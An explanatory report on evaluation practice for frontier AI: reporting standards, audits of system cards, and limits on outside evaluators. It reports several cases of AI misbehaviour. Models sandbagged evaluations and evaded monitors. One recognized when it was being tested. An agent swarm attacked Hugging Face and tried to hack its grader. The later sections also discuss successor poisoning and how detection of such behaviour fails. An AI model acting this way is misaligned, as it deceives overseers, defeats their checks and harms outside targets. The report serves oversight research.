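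Other standards cover other parts of an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist for the circumstances of an audit, such as how much computing power and data the auditors had and whether anyone reviewed their work. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire about how an evaluation works, with sections on context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Its worked examples include HumanEval, which runs code the model writes, and MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge answers.

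Researchers in particular fields are also writing their own lists. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who use an AI judge in medicine report results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed. A judge that contradicts one doctor may be wrong, or it may have given an answer that other doctors would defend.

### STREAM, a standard for system cards

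*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more demanding standard for dangerous-capability tests. The team included staff of METR, SecureBio and the policy research group GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a reviewer gives a system card one point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test doesn't normally have to meet all 28.

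The system card itself has to contain all the information. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores but the card omits them, the card gets no credit for them. McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place.

A company may leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. To discourage empty compliance, the criteria require specific facts. For example, questions about the test writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key replaced a vague question about how the developers built the test.

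STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the system card describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

### One score written out in full

Suppose a system card reports only that a model scored 83% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The table expands this score into an invented entry that follows STREAM's six groups. The threat and the 60% threshold are adapted from STREAM's examples. The confidence interval is from ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which uses a score of 83 on 100 questions as an example. That document is advice from Canada's member of the International Network.

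| STREAM group | Full entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test concerns novices with modest resources who try to make a dangerous pathogen and lack laboratory skills. Before running it, we decided that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would call for more tests. We print one typical question, without its sensitive details. |
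| Test construction | The model answered all 100 multiple-choice questions. Virologists wrote them, other virologists checked the answers, and a program did the scoring. |
| Elicitation | We tested the exact version we plan to release, but without its safety filters. It could reason before answering and had no internet access. We tuned the prompt on other questions. |
| Performance | The model scored 83% in one run, with a 95% interval of 74–89%. With a plain prompt it scored 76%. |
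| Baseline | Thirty science undergraduates averaged 60%. We paid them for correct answers and, unlike the model, they could search the web. |
| Interpretation | We can't rule out the ability. We can't confirm it either, because about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers wouldn't need. We will run an uplift study, and will withdraw our concern if novices do no better with the model than without it. We had two weeks to study the results, and nobody on the team disagreed. We expect our next model to score above 90%. |

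The 83% score is a warning, though it looks like a good grade without the rest of the entry. The whole interval lies above 60%, so the developer can't use the test to reassure anyone. Changing the prompt changed the score by seven points, which the interval doesn't cover. The interval matches Wilson's formula, while the usual method would have given about 76–90%.

The last row of the table is the most unusual part of the standard. STREAM asks developers to say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, to predict how models will score in the near future, and to report disagreements over what the results mean. Over time, such predictions would build a record for answering Apollo's question about how well today's tests forecast future systems.

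### What to keep secret

ISED Canada lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's criteria don't include conflicts of interest. If a company had paid the evaluator in the invented entry, the entry could still get full marks without mentioning the payment.

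The Canadian institute makes exceptions to its general rule of openness for dangerous test content, methods for getting around safeguards, and questions that developers could train on. It suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see sensitive material, and the developer might need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them.

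ISED Canada thinks evaluators may have to hold back a large share of a test's questions, because a developer can use even a published sample to generate similar training data. Evaluators can partly make up for the lost scrutiny by describing how they made and checked the dataset, and perhaps by publishing synthetic examples.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues measured how much documentation comes with public evaluation results. They combined scores from Every Eval Ever, the shared collection of results, with model catalogs and benchmark descriptions written by a language model in the BenchmarkCards format. To decide what a good report needs, they extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed people who run or use evaluations.

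The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. The main text is probably right, because an appendix lists 12 interviewees and also gives 101,955 results. The difference in results is about 0.1%, too small to affect the findings.

Their tool, Evaluation Cards, traces every score to a specific measurement. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", for example, turns out to refer to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The tool then applies four measures:

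| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer; for agents, also the harness, the plan and the limits on the run | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one item |
| Completeness | The average share of 28 fields filled in for a benchmark | The median for 635 benchmarks was 10.7% |
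| Provenance | Who reported the score | One party alone reported 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 51.9% of 181 groups with scores from several organizations differed by more than that |

A record needs only the two basic settings to pass the reproducibility check. It can pass without the exact prompt, so some of the tests behind the 3.5% of records that pass may still be impossible to repeat. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits on the run.

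Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, developers' records contained 0.0% of the two basic settings, and outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Because the models and benchmarks were the same, the gap can't be due to developers choosing benchmarks that are harder to document.

### What a blank field proves

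A blank field in Every Eval Ever means that someone who relies on the database can't find the setting there, but the evaluator may still have recorded or even published it. Most of the database's records come from a website about research papers, and a setting in a paper's appendix could easily be lost before it reaches the database.

The same problem may explain part of the gap between developers and outsiders. If more of the outsiders' results came from testing software that saves the temperature automatically, their records would be more complete even if developers were equally open in their own documents. Searching the original sources by hand for a few hundred of the missing settings would show how much of the gap reflects a difference in what the two groups reported.

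The median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, needs even more caution because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Of the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, the 64 with cards were 93% complete and the others 11%. Two of the 28 fields, a link to a plan registered in advance and a note on whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, were empty for every benchmark, so 93% is about the highest possible score. The median therefore mostly reflects how many cards the software had generated and is weak evidence of how well developers document their benchmarks.

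The 98.2% figure is sounder, but it weights obscure and famous models equally. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 41.4% of the 401 models had results reported by at least two organizations. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent results but 0.8% of safety results.

Some of the disagreements may be false alarms. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 15-question exam like the AIME, a single answer changes the score by 6.7 points. In another case, two organizations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the organizations may have tested different models. Even if they did, a reader who saw only the name and the score would have been misled.

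Reuel and colleagues give no grades, partly because they worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good test. Their tool shows technical readers which settings are missing, and shows other readers a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

### Academic papers that test old models

*Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, examined a different kind of report, academic papers that test AI models on work in fields such as medicine, law and education. It gives the example of an imaginary study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

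The researchers found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested a named language model on an applied task. A language model extracted the details, and two people checked a sample. For each paper, the researchers used Epoch's capability index to compare the best model tested with the best model available to the public at the time.

In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best available model. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about four points a year. In nearly 1,000 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although many of these papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT" and the researchers had to infer the version.

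The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a testing date. Where the date was missing, the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Teams that report their testing dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the gap may be larger in the other papers.

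Many papers also left out how the model was set up. Of the papers with available full text that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

The headline failure rate counts papers that fail in three ways at once:

- *Capability*: the best model tested was at least 12 points behind, or about one generation.
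- *Elicitation*: the paper used a bare prompt or default settings when better methods existed, or didn't say whether the model had reasoning or tools.
- *Interpretation*: the paper had no human comparison and also drew a conclusion about AI in general.

In medicine, law, education and science, 8.9% of papers failed all three. The rate rises to 36.8% if either fault alone counts as failing on interpretation.

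The elicitation test is also harsh on papers that the researchers could not read in full. They had the full text of only about a quarter of the papers and judged the rest by their abstracts. Abstracts rarely describe settings, so a paper with a careful methods section could still fail.

*Frontier Lag* doesn't show that any paper's result was wrong, because it didn't repeat the experiments with newer models. It found no significant difference between papers with negative conclusions and other papers in how far the tested models were behind the best available. That is evidence against the idea that pessimistic findings come mainly from weaker models. Testing an older model can be the right choice, for example if a hospital still uses it, as long as the abstract names the model.

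### Is disclosure the main problem?

Reuel and colleagues labeled each of their 730 recommendations by the stages of an evaluation it addressed. The most common label was reporting and transparency, at 44%. Only 2% dealt with instrumentation, meaning the tools, logging and technical set-up of a test. They concluded that the field sees its weaknesses more as failures to disclose than as failures in how people run tests.

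The numbers support a milder conclusion. Most recommendations had several labels, and about a quarter dealt with test design. When each recommendation could have only one type, 15% concerned reporting and 22% concerned design. The search also looked for guidelines, standards and frameworks, which tend to include a lot about documentation. The review didn't cover the newer work on testing agents, where the technical set-up matters most.

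Still, the shortage of advice on running tests is a problem. In CVE-Bench, the hacking test, agents could reach a server that should have been off limits. An evaluator who didn't know this could have filled in every field of a STREAM report and still published an inflated score. Better disclosure would have helped only if a reader had noticed the accessible server from the description or the logs.

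### Do checklists get used?

Reuel and colleagues raise the main practical objection to reporting standards, which is that they take time and few people use them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden low with a three-page template, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also think a clear list could save time for teams writing system cards under pressure to release a model.

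Evaluation Cards avoids most of the form-filling by collecting information automatically, but it can't collect what nobody has published. For example, in its own audit, every benchmark's record had a score, but none had a link to a plan registered in advance.

Authors also tend to report whatever is easiest. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2025 audit in which Ko and colleagues checked 159 medical papers from leading journals. Of these, 96.9% named the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

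Requiring researchers to report details seems to work better than urging them to. McCaslin and colleagues call the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 perhaps the most successful standard of this kind, and major machine-learning conferences now require authors to describe their models, data and code. *Frontier Lag* proposes that journals require three items from its own 13-item checklist: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. It estimates that reporting these would take about two sentences per paper, so it is hard to argue that they are too much of a burden. A full STREAM entry takes much more work, which is easier to justify when a company is using the result to argue that a model is safe to release.

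## Have frontier AI companies changed the evaluations they publish?

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published some of the most detailed model reports of the time, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports described tests for chemical and biological risks, but none included a sample question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which scored the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. STREAM came out after the reports, so the scores are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

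Two of the three researchers usually scored each test independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. For Google's report, only one did the initial scoring. The researchers sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalizing the scores.

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
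| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Each company could therefore improve a lot just by copying the others. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included describing the elicitation in full and naming concrete results that would have changed the conclusion.

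Such omissions can mislead readers. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in OpenAI's report, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The models may have tied in OpenAI's report because both had reached the easier version's ceiling. SecureBio hadn't published its recommendation when the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers about the easier format.

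Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw steady progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, which make the same results look like a warning. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

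In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of drawing conclusions that their test results didn't support, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies often reported strong scores on biology and hacking tests and then said that the models weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining why. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies elicited their models' abilities poorly and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

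*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives o3 as an example. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices real help in making known biological threats, which put them just below its High threshold. It based this judgment partly on four biology tests. OpenAI said one test was reaching saturation because o3 did so well on it, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Those scores don't rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI didn't say what scores would have convinced it that the model had one.

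Luca Righetti had found a similar gap in OpenAI's report on o1-preview, a model from September 2024. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI found that the model helped trained experts plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack significantly more than searching Google did, and raised the model's risk rating from "low" to "medium". That finding doesn't show whether the model could also help a novice. One reader replied that cloning genes isn't very hard and that most of the troubleshooting advice is already on YouTube. If so, some laboratory tests measure help that a determined beginner can get without AI.

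Some of the tests were also poor measures of the danger. ProtocolQA adds errors to public laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. It also argues that many questions in WMDP, another common test, resemble a science quiz more than real work.

OpenAI has since changed what its biology tests have to show. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI decided to treat the main reasoning model as High for biological and chemical risk. A company that treats a model as dangerous needs good evidence that its safeguards work, rather than low scores, to justify a release. The remaining question about capability is whether the model reaches the next threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the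 company's first to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

Anthropic faced the same question in November 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its second biology threshold. As part of the evidence, people worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
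- Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but couldn't tell how much higher the numbers would need to be to change it. The first two results are also guesses about what people could have done without the model, which a control group would measure directly. Teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools that didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability, so the trial may have underestimated the model. METR's guidelines call for evaluators to fix such problems and rerun the tasks.

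Mowshowitz did object to another of Anthropic's decisions, that the model hadn't crossed a threshold related to autonomy. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data but ultimately decides by "vibes", although most of its decisions are good. Outsiders have little to check when the company has to interpret a threshold after seeing the results.

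### What the public scorecards measure

Two regular scorecards cover more companies, but neither is mainly about evaluations. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, based on public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute published only the average grades.

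Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, the area closest to evaluations. OpenAI ranked first in that area because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. The experts also praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. Anthropic's elicitation may have improved since Stein-Perlman criticized it a year earlier, but the two judgments concern different tests.

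eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the overall scores don't certify how safely any model performs, since they also reflect governance and transparency. A company could raise its grade by publishing a whistleblower policy without improving a single test.

The other scorecard gives companies points for disclosing information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall probably reflects changes to the index, which added indicators on subjects such as data collection and monitoring and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports large drops for individual companies, including Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. Companies disclosed least about training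 data and computing power, so a low score is weak evidence about the quality of their safety tests.

### Comparing an early card with recent ones

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 documentation for GPT-4 with later cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These few documents illustrate the change but aren't a representative sample. Each entry describes one practice, which the company may not have followed throughout the card. The cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and those for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 date from autumn 2026. A dash marks an item the comparison doesn't cover.

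| Item | GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty intervals | None with the MMLU score | 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (GPT-6 Astra) | None labeled on the virology test (Claude Opus 4) | Labeled intervals on the virology test |
| Number of trials | No number of runs with the MMLU score | Results by number of attack attempts (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 participants in each of two scenarios (Claude Mythos 5.2) | – |
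| Elicitation | Five solved examples on MMLU | Not described in full (o3) | Not described in full (Claude Opus 4) | Not described in full |
| Human baseline | Rank among people who took the same exams | Experts' scores on the virology test (o3) | Experts' scores on the virology test (Claude Opus 4) | None on the virology test |
| Result that would change the conclusion | None stated | Tests grouped by risk threshold (GPT-6.2) | Thresholds for individual tests (Claude Opus 4), but unclear for the biology trial (Claude Mythos 5.2) | None stated |
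| Outside testing | The Alignment Research Center and over 50 outside experts | UK AISI, Apollo Research and Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra); SecureBio (GPT-6.2) | METR and UK AISI (Claude Mythos 5.2) | – |

Google has released several newer models, including Gemini 4, so its column may understate what it does now.

The largest change is in what the companies test. GPT-4's most prominent results came from exams written for people, whereas the 2026 cards report results from attacks on safeguards, agents carrying out tasks, and a trial in which experts used the model. Outside testers had already examined GPT-4 in March 2023, but specialist organizations now do more of this testing.

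Companies have made the least progress on stating what results would change their conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical biology thresholds, so readers can at least see which decision each test informs. Readers would also need to know what combination of scores would move the model from one level to the next. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results in advance, which it could revise as it learned more.

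### Longer reports and better ones

A report can be longer without being more rigorous. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, was 319 pages long. Even a reviewer who regularly reads these documents skipped some of it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Policymakers and journalists have less time and are likely to read only the summary, where a company states its conclusions.

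Some of the additions make the results more informative. OpenAI used attacker models to write the prompts for GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, and half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that was not used in training. This helps show whether the model learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the ones it had seen.

Another test lets an attacker respond to the model's answers over several turns, and counts the defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra's defense against instructions hidden in outside content worked 99.79% of the time on average. A defense with that success rate would block all of 100 independent attempts about 81% of the time, compared with 2% at the earlier figure of 96.23%. Requiring success in every attempt is closer to what METR and Apollo Research wanted than reporting an average.

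OpenAI also keeps a log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. It had already added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting. Publishing corrections is good scientific practice, but anyone who relied on the card at launch had the wrong health scores.

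Scores are still difficult to compare over time. OpenAI advises against comparing most of its scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It has also dropped some tests that recent models had saturated. These changes are sensible, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's models are becoming safer unless OpenAI retests its older models.

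New kinds of test can still have too few items to give precise results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test OpenAI calls exploratory, which asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If each result produced one yes-or-no prediction and a model got 15 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, barely distinguishable from chance.

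The models have also become harder to test. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Its scores fell slightly on the tests for the High biology threshold, and Mowshowitz worried that it might have underperformed on purpose. The cards now report this problem openly, but the problem makes their other results less trustworthy.

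Other practices got worse. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Reed and colleagues left out some companies because they had published no report on their flagship model or had said too little about biology tests. They also cite a 2025 *Financial Times* article reporting that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing.

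A bad evaluation result now has weaker consequences too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A better test is less useful if the company has reserved the right to go ahead whatever the result.

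### Did the calls cause the changes?

There is little evidence that the calls for a science of evaluations changed these reports, whether from companies crediting the calls, making changes soon after them, or adopting requests so specific that they are unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

OpenAI gives other reasons for its recent changes. The opening sections of the GPT-6 Astra card say that it introduced harder safety benchmarks because models had nearly saturated the old ones, and tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face. Those sections don't mention Apollo's call or STREAM. The o3 card said that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", which was also METR's and Apollo's main argument about elicitation, but anyone who works on these tests could have reached that conclusion independently.

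The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the calls caused companies to change their evaluations. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before any of the main calls appeared. Miller, an Anthropic researcher, published the best-known guide to error bars in November 2024. Six months later, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did not give labeled confidence intervals for the virology test, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If Miller's advice had been the main cause of the changes, Anthropic should have been among the first to follow it.

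Specific requests are a better test of whether companies are responding to these calls, because confidence intervals are ordinary statistics that a company could adopt for many reasons. STREAM asks companies to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, which is a much more unusual request. Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic for something like it more than a year after STREAM appeared. In early 2024, OpenAI published a sample question with the dangerous details removed, in a study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks, but its later o3 system card didn't include one.

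#### Laws

Legal duties better explain some of the newer documents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

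The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its index gave Meta a D+ and xAI a D- for risk assessment, so an appeal from researchers seems unlikely to have persuaded those two companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models also links to a "frontier compliance framework", a name that suggests a legal purpose.

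But the laws can't explain all of the changes in what companies publish. The three detailed reports from spring 2025 came out before California passed SB 53 and the EU finalized its Code of Practice. The state laws also mainly require frameworks, summaries and incident reports, so a company could run a badly designed biology test and still comply, as long as it described the result honestly.

The EU Code includes several of the qualities that the researchers called for, so the calls may also have affected companies indirectly, through the people who drafted the rules. A company's system card is unlikely to reveal such an effect.

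#### More capable models and competition

Companies also had to test more because their models could do more. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biological risk and was stepping up its testing as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI had less reason to run an expensive trial with teams of scientists for GPT-4. Greater capabilities explain why tests became more numerous and difficult, but not why a company would report uncertainty or a human baseline.

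Competition can discourage rigor, because a company that reports a wide interval around its score risks looking worse than a rival that reports only its best score. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how Google's PaLM looked strong on published benchmarks but later turned out to be worse for most uses than an earlier OpenAI model. Asking PaLM to reason step by step, which helps most models, often made it do worse. The article adds that companies may exaggerate without meaning to, because it is hard to know how good a model is.

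The transparency index researchers found little sign that customers reward companies for being more open. According to Stanford HAI, disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives.

#### People on both sides

Some of the calls came from inside the companies. Anthropic published one of the first in 2023, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. This makes it harder to tell whether a publication led a company to adopt a practice its own employees had recommended, or whether both came from work already under way.

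#### Direct requests

The best evidence that outsiders can change what companies do is that companies have answered specific requests. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked companies to report on their own models, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in late 2025 five companies took part in the AI Safety Index's survey for the first time.

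But participation can be selective. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports for the transparency index's 2025 edition. The researchers had to write the reports for six others, including Anthropic.

An outside test can have an even clearer effect. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. One early variant, with its outer safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Given this sequence, OpenAI almost certainly made the change because of SecureBio's finding. The variants with full safeguards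 had refused these requests all along, so users were never exposed to the fault in that test.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from the general calls, which gave outside groups the criteria for their scorecards and may have made companies more willing to answer. A fairer test would score the same companies' cards against STREAM before and after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Neither law is known to require companies to publish sample questions and the results that would change their minds. If companies begin to publish them, pressure from researchers would become a more plausible explanation.

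## What stands in the way of outside evaluators?

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have usually seen a model only shortly before its release, so better statistics or better questions would not have helped them catch it.

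Incidents like this one help explain why the calls in 2026 shifted from how to test models to who may test them, when, and with what freedom to publish. Evaluators still hadn't settled the questions of method. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

### Late, short and partial access

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seemed to lose its special access, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Early access later became more common, but the testing windows were short. METR had about ten days with early versions of o1 in 2024, and SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026.

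Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Short windows are especially harmful to elicitation, because evaluators may run out of time while the score is still rising.

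More time with the finished model would still leave gaps. Apollo Research gives three reasons:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might try to poison its successor, for example.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning.
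- A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

Secrecy is an obstacle on both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers want to protect their models and trade secrets, while evaluators need to keep their held-out questions private. An evaluator working inside a company can examine more, but running a secret test on the company's computers could expose the questions.

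### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is especially worrying in a model that can also deceive people. Apollo Research (2026) points out that such a model could look harmless in tests and act differently in use.

The problem is one of inference. A good result is evidence of good behavior only if a badly behaved model would have been less likely to get it. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks, and an evaluator gives it 500 similar test tasks. If the model recognizes a share $a$ of the tests and behaves well on all of those, the chance that the evaluator sees no sabotage at all is

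$$\bigl(1-0.02(1-a)\bigr)^{500}.$$

A model that never recognizes a test has a 0.004% chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence against sabotage at this rate. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, the chance rises to about 37%. If it recognizes all of them, it always passes, so the evaluator learns nothing no matter how many tests there are.

Even without deception, a model may treat an artificial scenario as an exercise, in which case its *bad* behavior may not carry over to real use either.

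Researchers have several ways to look for evaluation awareness, and each needs a different kind of access:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning | The raw reasoning, not a summary | Misses a model that recognizes a test without writing this down |
| Ask the model to tell test transcripts from real ones | Transcripts of real use, which the developer holds | Shows that it can tell them apart when asked, not that it does so unprompted |
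| Suppress internal activity linked to recognizing tests, then rerun the test | The model's internals | The change may affect behavior for other reasons |
| Compare behavior in tests with behavior in monitored use | The company's monitoring records | Real tasks may differ from the tests in other ways |

These methods measure different things, so their rates aren't interchangeable. If a model mentions testing in 10% of transcripts, that figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate of how often it recognizes a test. A fall in the rate could mean the tests have become more realistic or the model has stopped commenting on them.

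*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) says there is now direct evidence that frontier models can detect both that they are being evaluated and what the evaluation is for. A model that recognizes a test of hacking ability could underperform only on that test, so its overall scores would look normal.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internals. The demand for access is partly about method, because an evaluator who sees only a model's final answers can use almost none of the checks in the table.

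### The promises of September 2026

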